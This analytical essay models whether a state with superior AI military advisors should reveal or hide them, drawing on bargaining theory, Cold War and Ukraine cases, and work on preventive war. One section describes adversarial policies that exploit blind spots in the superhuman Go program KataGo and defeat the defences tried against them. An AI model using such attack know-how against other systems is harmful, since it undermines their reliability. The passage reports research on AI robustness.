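Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, suggests a different kind of evidence. In his model, a state that knows its own strength can deliberately reduce its ability to fight as it makes a final demand. This can signal strength if the handicap harms a weak state's chances more than a strong state's. Stronger states then accept larger handicaps, and the other side is more likely to give way when the handicap is larger. The other side still fights some of the time, and that risk keeps weak states from copying the signal.

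In a version of the valley where the leading state makes the final demand, a state with even odds of winning a war can safely ask for 0.6. A state with the advisors can ask for 0.9, but a state without them could bluff by making the same demand. To make that bluff unprofitable, the rival has to respond to a demand for 0.9 with war 60 percent of the time.

Suppose the leading state publicly leaves part of its army far from the border. Its advisors can work around the gap, so its chance of winning falls only from 0.8 to 0.78, while a state without advisors would drop from 0.5 to 0.2. The leading state then asks for 0.88, the most the rival would give up to a state with a 0.78 chance of winning. A bluffer that had to fight would expect only 0.1, so the rival needs to fight only about 36 percent of the time to discourage bluffing. Although the leading state has made itself weaker, its average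 result rises from 0.78 to about 0.81.

Switching off its AI advisors would be the worst handicap for the leading state to choose, because doing so would return a strong state to even odds and take nothing from a weak one. The leading state has to give up something that good advice can replace, such as surprise or a reserve division. The rival must also be able to see the handicap and be sure that the leading state can't quickly undo it. If the rival makes the final offer, the leading state gains nothing by signaling. With the handicap, it would expect 0.68 from war, so the rival would offer it 0.68 rather than the 0.7 it would have offered at full strength. A handicap also shows only that a government is confident, and its advisors may have misled it about the odds.

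Reich uses a historical example from the American Civil War. After the Union army's defeats near Richmond in the summer of 1862, Abraham Lincoln proposed to declare the slaves in Confederate territory free. His secretary of state, William Seward, warned that Britain and France, which were considering intervening on the Confederate side, would see this as desperation. Lincoln waited until after the Union's victory at Antietam. Reich interprets the delay as a handicap, because Lincoln held back a measure that would have hurt the Confederacy in order to show that he could win without it.

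It is not clear that Britain saw the Emancipation Proclamation as a sign of strength, even though Lincoln had waited for a victory before issuing it. British newspapers still mocked it as "Lincoln's last card", and two senior British ministers responded with new calls for action. The victory at Antietam did push Britain away from intervening, but a battlefield victory is itself evidence of strength, so the case does little to show that waiting to issue the proclamation helped.

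### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States did something close to publishing its forecasts of a rival's moves. It first shared intelligence privately with NATO allies. According to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, public disclosures began on 3 December 2021, when the Washington Post printed declassified material with satellite images of Russian forces near the border. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the United States warned of an offensive as early as the start of 2022, with 100 battalion tactical groups and an estimated 175,000 personnel.

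In the following weeks, the American and British governments described possible Russian plots to fabricate a pretext and quickly blamed Russian intelligence services for cyberattacks. Stars and Stripes (2022), a newspaper for the American armed forces, reports that Washington kept its sources and methods secret throughout. On 18 February, President Joe Biden warned that the invasion would come within the week. The Intercept (2022) recounts that he also predicted Russia would falsely claim that Ukrainian forces had attacked civilians in the Donbas, a region in eastern Ukraine partly held by separatists. Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February.

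Many of those who needed the warning did not believe it. Stars and Stripes mentions scepticism in Western European capitals, and both the Ukrainian government and French defence intelligence believed until the last hours that Russia was bluffing or would not dare to invade. The Diplomat (2022), a magazine on Asian affairs, recalls the speech in which Secretary of State Colin Powell argued that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. The invasion turned up only a few expired chemical shells, and the speech became a well-known example of unreliable American intelligence.

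Outsiders can check only some parts of an intelligence assessment. Anyone with satellite images could confirm that Russian units had moved far from their home districts, and Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, notes that there was more reliable open reporting on Russian military activity than ever before. But the images could not show Vladimir Putin's intentions, and the allies said that their assessments did not cover them.

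Putin could judge the forecast better than any of the sceptics because it was about his own plans, so disbelief is a poor explanation of why he went ahead. The disclosures gave him evidence that Washington knew what he was preparing, but not that he would lose. The United States and its allies were not going to send troops to fight in Ukraine, so their knowledge could hurt Russia only indirectly, through sanctions and help for the Ukrainians. A government that expected to win had no reason to call off a war just because its opponents had seen it coming. A correct forecast by the leading state in the valley therefore deters a rival only if the rival can also see how the forecast would make it lose the war.

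Because the Americans hid their methods, an outsider also couldn't tell how much of their success came from good analysis and how much from intercepted messages or human agents. A rival that receives an accurate forecast from an AI advisor might likewise look for a traitor instead of revising its view of the odds. Public warnings are also flawed as evidence, because if Putin had cancelled the invasion, many sceptics would have concluded that the Americans had been wrong again.

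Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters that the campaign had also made a staged pretext harder to use and helped unite the allies behind tough sanctions, NBC Washington reported. Warner had a political interest in making these claims, but they are plausible, and neither effect required Putin to change his mind.

### Whether very capable advisors would share what they know

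A machine may be able to convince a rival more easily than a spokesman could. Two sides with good enough AI advisors ought to find some way to compare their strength, agree on how a war would probably end, and divide the stakes without fighting. Clifton takes this possibility seriously for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) on preventing conflict between such systems. An AGI might copy itself and let the other side inspect the copy until that side is satisfied. The two sides could also have copies examine each other in isolation and send back only the information needed for a deal.

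Clifton also describes a conditional exchange. One side reveals its strength and its secret technology after the other has committed not to exploit what it learns. The two then hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. In the valley, the leading state would win the lottery 80 percent of the time, so the lottery is worth 0.8 to it and 0.2 to the rival. Each is 0.1 better off than in a war. If both sides can make such disclosures and commitments, a peaceful solution like this is always available.

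Clifton gives several reasons why even very capable systems might fight. In the early stages of AGI development, a system may be able to start a destructive conflict before it can make itself transparent to others. Redesigning itself to be transparent could also take time that it can't spare in a race with a competitor. Some facts about a side's willingness to fight may be so complicated that others can learn them only by running resource-intensive simulations. Sharing information also doesn't help if each side has already committed to demands that the other won't accept.

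Another difficulty is that human leaders make the final decisions, and they can't be copied and sent to a rival for inspection as an AI advisor can. Even if each side could fully inspect the other's advisor, it would still have to guess what the other's leaders would do. The leaders would also have to accept a verdict they couldn't check, and perhaps give up most of a disputed valley because of it.

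Goldstein's doubts are about measurement. He writes about a war between AI systems and humanity, and some of his reasons apply only there, such as the differences between silicon and living bodies, but others apply equally to two states. There is no record of past wars fought with such systems, researchers have little insight into how the systems reach their plans, and a system that does well in tests may behave unpredictably in a new setting. Goldstein adds that bluffing may have a larger effect than usual when everyone is already so uncertain.

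He also considers the objection that both sides may find the odds hard to estimate without disagreeing about them. He replies that they may analyse the same data with very different tools. In the valley this is true by definition, since only one side has the better advisors. The optimistic view is most convincing when both sides are capable enough to check each other's work, but the rival would have to rely either on the leading state's system or on its own weaker judgement. After reading the same exercise records, the leading state's advisors might still put the odds at 0.8 and the rival's generals at 0.5, leaving no deal that both sides would accept.

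## What a demonstration gives away

Once the rival's generals read in the exercise records that the leading state expects one of their brigades to arrive late, they can station that brigade closer to the border. This lowers the leading state's chance of winning from 0.8 to a lower value, p′. The leading state has to weigh that drop against what it would gain by avoiding a war.

### How much leakage a state can afford

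If the leading state hides its advisors, the rival concedes at most 0.6 of the valley, so the two sides fight and the leading state expects 0.7. If it reveals the advisors, a war is worth only p′ − 0.1 to it, and a rival that makes the final offer will offer exactly that. With p′ at 0.75, for example, the leading state would get 0.65. Any leakage makes it better off hiding the advisors and fighting.

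The result changes if the two sides split the gains from peace equally. A peaceful settlement saves them a total of 0.2, so the leading state gets p′ − 0.1 plus half of 0.2, which is p′. The leading state then does better by revealing the advisors whenever p′ is above 0.7.

| Who sets the terms | Leading state's share after a demonstration | Revealing pays if p′ is above | Leakage it can afford |
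|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | p′ − 0.1 | 0.8 | None |
| Neither (equal split) | p′ | 0.7 | Less than 0.1 |
| The leading state | p′ + 0.1 | 0.6 | Less than 0.2 |

In each row, the leading state gains from revealing its advisors only if it loses less through leakage than its own share of what the two sides save by not fighting. It does not take the rival's share into account. With an equal split and p′ at 0.65, revealing the advisors lowers the leading state's payoff by 0.05 but raises the rival's from 0.1 to 0.35. The rival would gladly promise to concede 0.72 in return for seeing the records. But once it has read them and moved its brigade, it can hold out for an equal split at 0.65, so the leading state has no reason to trust the promise. Leakage therefore creates a commitment problem in a dispute that previously involved only private information.

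Secrecy has drawbacks that make hiding less attractive than it appears in the table. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the American admiral Bradley Fiske's argument that only an expert user gets the most out of a fighting machine. Officers who have never practised with a secret weapon are likely to use it badly, and an AI advisor that only a few cleared officers may consult has the same drawback. If secrecy lowers the leading state's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.75, hiding and fighting is worth 0.65, and under an equal split revealing is better when p′ is above 0.65.

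Using the advantage in a war also demonstrates it. After a few battles, the rival's generals would notice that the enemy was always waiting for them, and they would start to change their habits. The figure of 0.8 is therefore more plausible for a short war than for a long one.

### Which secrets governments have kept

In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, described his department's policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." This doesn't specify which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest that officials ask how unique a capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. A government should hide a capability that it can't replace and that the adversary can easily counter. It can risk revealing one that has substitutes if the adversary would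 be slow to respond.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, use similar conditions to explain what states do in long peacetime competitions. Earlier scholarship mostly considered crises and wars, when losing a secret can soon lead to losing a battle. In peacetime, the loss matters only if war comes while the capability is still useful. If a demonstration would lower the leading state's chance of winning by 0.15, and there is a one-in-ten chance of war before its advisors are out of date, the expected loss is 0.015 of the valley. If the demonstration also keeps a wavering ally on its side, and that is worth 0.03, the leading state should go ahead. In a crisis, the same 0.15 loss would be too large for the leading state to accept, even under an equal split.

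The Reagan administration revealed a secret of the less valuable kind in 1983, after Soviet air defence shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. It released American intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about the incident. According to Green and Long, this ability to listen to low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique. To block the interception, the Soviet Union would have had to pay for new procedures and encryption, and its air defence forces were powerful enough to resist a major overhaul. They offer this as a possible reason for the decision, though the political value of exposing the lie might have been enough on its own.

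At about the same time, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING that used electronic warfare to interfere with the Soviet military's command and control, including control of its nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could have fixed the vulnerabilities fairly easily, so Washington had good reason not to hint at what it could do. If the sources' account is accurate, the other side found out anyway, and the Soviet Union may have fixed the weaknesses in its nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. Washington would then have lost the programme's military value after already giving up its deterrent value by keeping it secret.

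The most instructive case is the American navy's success in tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviet Union would respond by building quieter submarines. Green and Long write that a spy ring gave the secret away, that those fears proved correct, and that the United States needed years to recover even part of the capability.

They probably mean the ring around John Walker, an American naval communications specialist. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, as saying that the spying had gone on for 18 years. The navy's top officer named anti-submarine warfare as the area of greatest potential damage. But the foreword to Cote's history of anti-submarine warfare dates truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. If the ring passed on the secret early, the Soviet navy took well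 over a decade to make full use of it, which suggests that an adversary can know its weakness long before it can correct it.

The Soviet navy also moved its submarines to protected waters near home, which Holmes calls "bastions", as longer-range missiles made this possible. Better American tracking was one reason for the move, so the Soviet Union didn't need a full account of the American methods to respond. The valuable secret was how well the tracking worked, since the Soviet Union could learn without spies that its submarines were targets. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred this from official American statements.

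A state can lose an advantage to countermeasures, but also when the capability spreads to other states. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this second risk for clandestine capabilities in *Correspondence*, an exchange that included Green and Long. The risk bears on Green and Long's first condition, because a technology that its owner can easily duplicate may also be easy for others to copy. Being able to build a second system helps protect the owner against countermeasures, but not against a rival that builds the same system.

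Under these conditions, some of the AI advisors' findings are safer to reveal than others. Suppose the advisors have noticed that the rival always brings up its reserves by the northern road, and that its junior officers never act without orders. The rival can change the road overnight, but it would need years to produce officers who take the initiative, and its senior commanders might resist the reform, as the Soviet air defence forces would have resisted theirs. A leading state that wants to demonstrate its advantage should therefore prefer to reveal the second finding. It should reveal the first only if its advisors can soon find another habit to exploit.

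A slow response by the rival also has a drawback for the leading state. If the rival concedes 0.75 of the valley now and then spends five years training better officers, it will be able to reopen the settlement. The leading state may therefore get good terms from its demonstration and later have to fight for them at worse odds.

### Posing as the weaker side

The leading state can reveal its strength through its demands as well as through the evidence it chooses to show. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) models a player that knows whether it is strong or weak and a rival that does not. The informed player makes a single demand. If the rival refuses, war follows, but the rival can first pay to mobilise extra forces. Those forces are worth the expense only if the first player is strong.

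The valley can represent Slantchev's setting if the leading state makes the final demand and the rival can mobilise at a cost of 0.1. Suppose mobilisation affects the odds as follows.

| Leading state's chance of winning | Rival does not mobilise | Rival mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| With AI advisors | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Without AI advisors | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The rival gives up 0.1 to mobilise. In return, it gains 0.2 against a state with the advisors, but only 0.05 against a state without them. It therefore breaks even when it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the state has them. Suppose it starts out thinking the chance is one in two.

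There is then a stable outcome in which a state without the advisors demands 0.7 of the valley. A state with them demands 0.8 half the time and otherwise demands 0.7, as if it were weak. The rival always accepts a demand for 0.7 and refuses a demand for 0.8 a third of the time.

Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. A demand for 0.7 lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the advisors exist to one in three. War is then worth 0.3 to the rival, the same as accepting. A demand for 0.8 proves that the advisors exist, so the rival would mobilise before fighting, and war would be worth 0.2, also the same as accepting. A state with the advisors gets 0.7 for certain from the smaller demand. If it makes the larger one, the rival accepts two times in three, which gives the state 0.8, and otherwise fights a war worth 0.5 to the state, for the same average of 0.7. A state without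 the advisors doesn't bluff, because the larger demand would give it an average of only 0.65.

In this example the strong state poses as weak to avoid the risk of being open about its strength, and its modest demand never leads to war. Slantchev shows that the strong state has a more dangerous motive when it would rather fight even a prepared enemy than accept the modest settlement. Low costs of war make this more likely. The strong state then makes the modest demand only if the rival will sometimes refuse it and enter the war unprepared.

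Slantchev finds that a state hides its strength less often when the rival's preparations would do more damage. Concealment is then more valuable if it works, but the rival is also more careful. If mobilising cut the advisors' chance of winning to 0.55 instead of 0.6, the rival would mobilise once it saw a one-in-four chance that the state was strong. The state would have to make its modest demand smaller to avoid alarming the rival, and a strong state would pose as weak only a third of the time.

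Slantchev also drops the assumption that preparation has fixed effects and lets both players choose how hard to fight. Each player's chance of winning is its share of their combined effort. The strong player still does worse the more its opponent believes in its strength, because the opponent fights harder.

These results weaken the unravelling argument that silence must mean weakness. A strong state that could easily produce evidence of its strength may still prefer to look weak, because the gain in safety or surprise makes up for what it loses in the negotiation. Looking weak also makes it harder for the strong state to learn from the rival. If the rival takes risks in the crisis, the strong state can't tell whether the rival is really confident or has only believed the deception.

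Slantchev's historical example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American-led United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea, and China wanted to stop them from unifying Korea on American terms. It issued warnings but hid its preparations. Its soldiers marched at night and stood still if aircraft appeared by day. In late November, the American command in the Far East thought it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", but China had moved more than 300,000 troops into Korea. On 24 November, the American general Douglas MacArthur launched what he expected to be the final offensive, and a massive Chinese counter-attack defeated it.

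If China had shown its army, the United States might have stopped short of the Chinese border. But American aircraft could also have destroyed the army before it fought, and Washington might have sent a larger force. The case fits the model well, though it doesn't establish how China's leader, Mao Zedong, weighed these risks. Slantchev allows that by the time Mao resolved to intervene, China may have been unable to deter the United States without open Soviet support, in which case hiding the army gave up no chance of deterrence.

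Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, finds a similar problem when states can communicate only through words. In his model, a deterring state either makes a threat or keeps quiet. The target decides whether to take the disputed action and whether to prepare for war, and then either side may attack. A state that is ready to fight sometimes keeps quiet because a threat would cause the target to prepare. If war follows and the target would have backed down after a threat, Trager calls it a "diplomatically avoidable war". He shows that such wars can occur when the deterring state thinks the target is very likely to resist, but the target doesn't expect the deterring state to fight. A leading state with hidden AI advisors could easily be in that position.

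The target's ability to prepare can also help prevent a war. A state unwilling to fight has a reason not to make a threat that might lead the target to arm and then attack. In a numerical example, a threat raises the target's estimate of the chance that the other side would fight from 14 to 31 percent. The target backs down 66 percent of the time after a threat and never without one. Something similar applies in the valley, where a weak state that falsely claimed to have the advisors could provoke a mobilisation that lowered its own odds from 0.5 to 0.45. The danger of a hostile response discourages strong states from revealing their advantage, but it also helps make them believable when they do.

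### Proof that it can be done

A demonstration can help a rival even if it reveals nothing about how the method works, because it shows that the method exists. Suppose the rival could build advisors as good as the leading state's by spending 0.12 of the valley's value, and that working advisors would restore even odds and save it 0.3. If the rival sees only a 30 percent chance that such advisors are possible, it expects to gain 0.09 from trying, which is less than it would spend, so it doesn't try. The correct sealed forecast that raised its belief to 0.63 also raises the expected gain to about 0.19. The evidence that makes the rival concede this year therefore also gives it reason to start a competing programme.

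AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, may have had such an effect on the Chinese military. It defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes how Lee's defeat led the People's Liberation Army to hold high-level seminars and symposiums. Other countries' wars had usually shaped the army's ideas about modernisation, but this time it was learning from a game. Its strategists took the victory as a sign that AI could do the kind of analysis commanders do, perhaps better than they could.

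Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, find that China's 2015 military strategy already expected a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for warfare built around AI. AlphaGo probably gave this existing idea more urgency, though the timing suggests imitation, especially since China published a national AI plan later in 2017 that aims for world leadership by 2030. DeepMind had also published its methods, so the case can't show what effect the demonstration alone would have had. China's interest in command AI also didn't produce a working system straight away. The press reported on the beach-landing agent from its military university a decade after Lee's defeat.

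Showing one system may also reveal something about others. *Dual Use Deception* makes this point about arms control, where a state must open its facilities to prove that it is keeping an agreement. The paper argues that exposing other capabilities is a greater danger when a technology is highly integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the leading state's AI advisors run on the same model as its intelligence analysis, a rival that studies the advisors also learns about the analysis.

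### Answers as training material

A rival that knows advisors are possible still has to build one, and the answers of an existing system can help. In distillation, developers put many questions to a stronger model, collect its answers and train their own model to give similar ones. They don't need the stronger model's code or training data. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but its developers avoid much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

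In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI complained to a US congressional committee about distillation by DeepSeek. These are companies' accusations against their competitors, and they do not establish how much of the competitors' progress came from copied answers.

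Even so, the number of exchanges roughly indicates how much the leading state would risk. A sealed forecast is a single answer. A week of questioning by the rival's officers might yield a few thousand, and the officers could choose questions that reveal how the system reasons. That is far less material than the companies describe, but a small set of well-chosen answers can still help improve a model that is already capable. Copied answers also wouldn't include the intelligence behind them, so a rival could learn how the advisor compares two plans without learning where its information about the rival's army came from.

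### Looking for weak points

The rival may not need an equally good advisor if it can find positions in which the leading state's advisor fails. The best evidence that very strong systems have such weaknesses comes from KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. In its most effective attack, it led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, which KataGo apparently did not detect was in danger until too late.

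Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs that the attackers hadn't trained against. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a 2024 follow-up, tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers defeated all three.

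A state that let its rival play against its advisor would therefore have reason to worry, even if the advisor won every game. However, the attackers in these studies could play against an exact copy of KataGo as often as they liked. An afternoon's match gives far less access, and no army can fight thousands of practice wars. The transfer to other Go programs suggests that the rival could partly get around this by distilling a copy of the advisor and searching the copy for weaknesses, but it is unknown whether those weaknesses would carry over to a real war. The human officers between the advisor and the army might also notice advice that made no sense, though several people handled the American analyst's report on the Chinese ship before anyone noticed a problem.

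### Becoming unpredictable

The rival has one countermeasure that requires no knowledge of the advisor. Suppose its reserves can take a northern or a southern road, and the leading state can block only one. If the road they take is open, the reserves always arrive in time by the northern road and 80 percent of the time by the southern road. The rival's staff has always preferred the northern road, so a good forecast lets the leading state block it, and the reserves never arrive.

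If the rival finds out that it is predictable, it can choose its road at random. If it takes the northern road with a probability of four in nine and the southern road otherwise, its reserves get through in time in about 44 percent of cases, whichever road the leading state blocks, and no forecaster can lower that rate.

The sealed forecast reveals this even when the leading state hides its method completely, because the rival only needs to know that the advisors predicted its manoeuvres.

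Unpredictability also has drawbacks. Against an opponent that could only guess which road to block, the rival would have done slightly better by always taking the northern road, which would have been open half the time, than by varying its route. Troops who have drilled for one route also perform worse on another, and a general can't randomize the location of his ports or the length of his supply lines. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, selective disclosure can lead adversaries to waste resources, and a rival might waste them by randomizing all its routines for fear of an AI advisor.

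### How long the advantage would last in any case

What a demonstration gives away matters less if the rival is about to catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If advisor advantages last about as long, secrecy protects an advantage that will soon disappear. For a leading state that hides its advisors, a war next month is still worth 0.7. If the crisis comes in two years and the rival has caught up by then, a war is worth 0.4, and the state has missed the chance to use its advantage in peacetime.

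The seven-month estimate may be a poor guide to the gap in military advice because it compares general models by their performance on tests. To have a decisive advisor advantage, a state also needs data about its particular rival, exercises to test the advice, and commanders who trust it enough to act on it. A rival could match the model within a year and still lack the rest. Developers also keep some of their best systems private, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the public one.

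A short-lived advantage also makes a demonstration less effective. If a rival is fully convinced of the leading state's strength but expects to match it in seven months, it has little reason to give up 70% of the valley this spring and will ask for another round of talks in the autumn.

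## How disclosure can provoke a preventive strike

A rival that expects to fall behind has more reason to act soon than one that expects to catch up within months, and a demonstration may be its first solid evidence that it is falling behind. In most of the examples so far, the leading state had working AI advisors when it revealed them. Suppose instead that the advisors will be ready next year, and the leading state shows the rival a convincing prototype today. Each side would still have an even chance of winning a war this year, so the prototype would not discourage the rival from fighting now. But the rival would learn from it that its position will soon be much worse.

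### Why states can fight without any secrets

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) studies two states that know everything relevant about each other, so private information can't cause them to fight. They divide a stream of benefits, such as the yearly income from a valley, but neither can commit to a future division. Either can go to war to secure an expected share permanently, although war destroys part of the benefits. The balance of power between them is also changing.

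To avoid a war, the side that is about to become stronger has to make peace worth at least as much to its opponent as fighting now. It can offer everything the two sides have to divide this year, but its promises about later years are only partly believable, because once it is strong it won't accept less than it could get by fighting. If this year's concession and the believable part of the later ones add up to less than the opponent expects from a war now, the opponent attacks before the other side becomes stronger.

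Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over land that brings military strength and in attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first. He also thinks disputes over things that can't be divided, which Fearon had treated separately, result from the inability to commit. The two sides could settle such a dispute by the kind of lottery Clifton describes if each could trust the other to accept losing.

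Powell's criticism of theories based on private information matters for disclosure. In the standard versions, a state that fully understood its adversary would always rather satisfy it than fight. Powell thinks this gives a strange account of the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was unsure whether it was the first step in an eastward expansion. Once Germany had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more certain about Hitler's aims and less willing to accommodate them. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to satisfy Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

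Powell acknowledges that Germany may also have misjudged Britain's determination, but he finds it much harder to explain the German air offensive and invasion plans of summer 1940 that way. The parallel with AI advisors is loose, because Britain was learning about an opponent's aims, while the rival in the valley would be learning about an opponent's strength. In both cases, though, better information can convince a government to fight rather than wait.

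### The valley over several years

Suppose the valley yields benefits every year, and both sides value each year's share at 0.9 of the previous year's. This year then has a weight of 10 percent in each side's average payoff over time, and all later years together have a weight of 90 percent. The leading state's chance of winning a war is 0.5 this year and 0.8 from next year on, and both governments know this. A war permanently decides who owns the valley and lowers each side's average payoff by 0.1.

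If the rival strikes now, it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it keeps the peace, the leading state can offer it at most the whole valley this year, which adds 0.1 to the rival's average payoff. From next year, the leading state won't accept less than 0.7, its expected payoff from a war. If the rival still sets the terms then, it keeps 0.3, so peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 to it.

| Who sets the terms from next year | Rival's share from next year | Most that peace is worth to the rival | Striking now |
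|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Neither (equal split of the gains) | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| The leading state | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.4 |

The rival strikes in all three cases. The result is wasteful, since an equal division every year would give each side 0.5 instead of 0.4, but the leading state can't commit to dividing equally.

Powell's general condition gives the same answer for the first row. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what the two sides can secure by fighting at time t, where side 1 is growing stronger. B is the total value to be shared and δ is the discount factor, here 0.9. Peace breaks down if

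δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is the shift in power, 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23 in the valley. The right side is what the two rivals save by not fighting, 1 − (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.2.

The rival gains only 0.03 by striking if it will still set the terms later, but 0.21 if the leading state will set them. Better AI advisors make the second case more likely, because they can estimate the smallest share the rival would accept. Skill in negotiation would not provoke a strike by itself, because if the odds of winning a war were even, a leading state that set the terms would still have to leave the rival 0.4, as much as the rival could get by fighting. The rival therefore has a much stronger motive to strike when the advisors improve both the leading state's odds and its bargaining than when they improve only its odds.

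The speed of the change matters too. If the leading state's chance of winning rose steadily to 0.8 over three years instead of one, it could give up the whole valley for three years. Peace would then be worth up to 0.49 to a rival that kept setting the terms, and that rival would no longer gain by striking. The rival would still gain by striking if the leading state set the terms. The leading state could also give up something that protects the rival later, such as a ridge that is easy to defend. If its own chance of winning then rose only to 0.75, peace would be worth about 0.42 to a rival that set the terms, which is also enough to prevent a strike.

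In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) describe large, rapid shifts in economic power as exceedingly rare. A software advantage could arrive faster than one based on economic growth, although an army would still need time to learn to use the software.

### What a war would cost the rival

The rival's motive also depends on how much damage it would suffer in a war. If it will set the terms later, it has no reason to strike once that damage exceeds 0.13. If the leading state will set the terms, the limit is 0.4. With damage of 0.4, a strike is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to the rival, which it can already get from this year's concession even if it loses the whole valley afterwards.

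A war against a nuclear power could easily cost that much. The rival's own nuclear weapons also give it less to fear from waiting. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, one guest pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage on issues Russia cares enough about, because Russia can threaten moves that risk nuclear escalation. This requires that each side be able to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of its own, which Nikita Lalwani calls the central pillar of nuclear deterrence in the same interview.

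The limit of 0.4 assumes that the leading state will never demand more than the valley. If it could later demand other territory, or a change of government, the rival would lose much more by waiting. Suppose the leading state can offer only the valley this year, but its later demands will stop only where the rival would rather fight. Striking is then better for the rival than waiting as long as its losses from war would be below 2.2, more than twice the value of the valley. A rival that fears for its survival may therefore accept a war that would make no sense over the valley alone.

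### Revealing the advisors before or after they are ready

If the advisors already work when the leading state reveals them, it is too late for the rival to prevent the advantage by striking. A war is then worth only 0.1 to the rival, no more than the worst settlement in the table. The demonstration can therefore deter a strike, even though it would have provoked one a year earlier.

Keeping quiet during development is also less dangerous than hiding a finished system. The odds stay even until the advisors become useful, so a rival that believes they are even is right, and the two governments can reach a deal. After that, secrecy may lead the rival to underestimate the leading state.

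In practice, the advisors may become ready gradually. Suppose they have already raised the leading state's chance of winning to 0.65, and it will reach 0.8 next year. A strike is worth 0.25 to the rival, still more than the 0.19 it can get from peace if the leading state will set the terms. The rival has a motive to strike until the leading state's current chance of winning reaches about 0.71. It may also notice the programme before then, or overestimate its progress.

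### Who expects such strikes

Most of the recent literature on preventive attacks concerns AGI or superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such systems could do much more than advise leaders, such as design new weapons, so estimates of the risk that they would provoke an attack are only a rough guide to the risk that AI advisors would.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, rivals will sabotage its project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other. They consider such sabotage relatively easy and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this situation. They hope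 the threat will deter states from making such a bid.

Two precedents illustrate the temptation to act early. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so these cases are better evidence that governments consider preventive wars than that they start them.

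Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are much less worried. They developed a framework of the variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Suppose that, in the valley example, the leading state already has its advisors and the rival will have equally good ones by next year. War now is worth 0.7 to the leading state. Even if the rival gave up the whole valley this year and let the leading state set the terms afterwards, peace would be worth only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 to the leading state. The leading state therefore has a reason to attack before the rival catches up. A demonstration that inspires the rival to build its own advisors could provoke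 a strike by the state that gave it.

One plausible reason for Burdette and Demelash's finding is that a state with a monopoly has seen what its systems can do and would fight at good odds, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to rely on a forecast and fight at worse odds.

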